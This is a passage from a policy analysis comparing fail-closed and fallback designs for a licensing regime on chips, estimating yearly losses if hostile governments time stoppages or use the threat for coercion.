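Suppose attacks become more frequent in proportion to the damage they do. A stoppage that costs $3 billion still comes once every 20 years, as before. If the economy becomes ten times as dependent on licensed chips, a stoppage costs $30 billion and comes once every two years. The average loss is then $15 billion a year, compared with $1.5 billion under the fixed-rate model. To justify fail-closed, the cut in risk would have to be 1.5 percentage points a year, a hundred times the base case.

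The assumption that attacks become more frequent in direct proportion to the damage they would cause is a guess, and it probably overstates the increase. Few groups could carry out such an attack, and a state that did so would risk retaliation. But even if the frequency grew only with the square root of the damage, the yearly loss would be about $4.7 billion, three times what the fixed-rate model gives.

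An accidental stoppage falls on an average day, but a hostile government would pick the week of an invasion or a banking crisis, when each day offline does far more damage than usual. It might attack the backup sites first to make the stoppage last longer. Years without an attack would be little reassurance, because a licensing regime would be least worth attacking in its first years, when few services depended on it.

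Coercion can cost a great deal without appearing in the model. If a government makes $1 billion in trade concessions every year because it fears losing $3 billion in a stoppage, the chips never stop and the recorded loss is zero.

A fallback that keeps hospitals and ordinary services running reduces both the damage from each attack and the reason to attack. In the tenfold case, a fallback that avoids 90% of the damage brings each stoppage back down to $3 billion and the frequency back to once in 20 years, so the yearly loss drops from $15 billion to $150 million. If the fallback again gives up 20% of a full halt's protection, the full halt is better only when it cuts the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar harm by more than about 7.4 percentage points.
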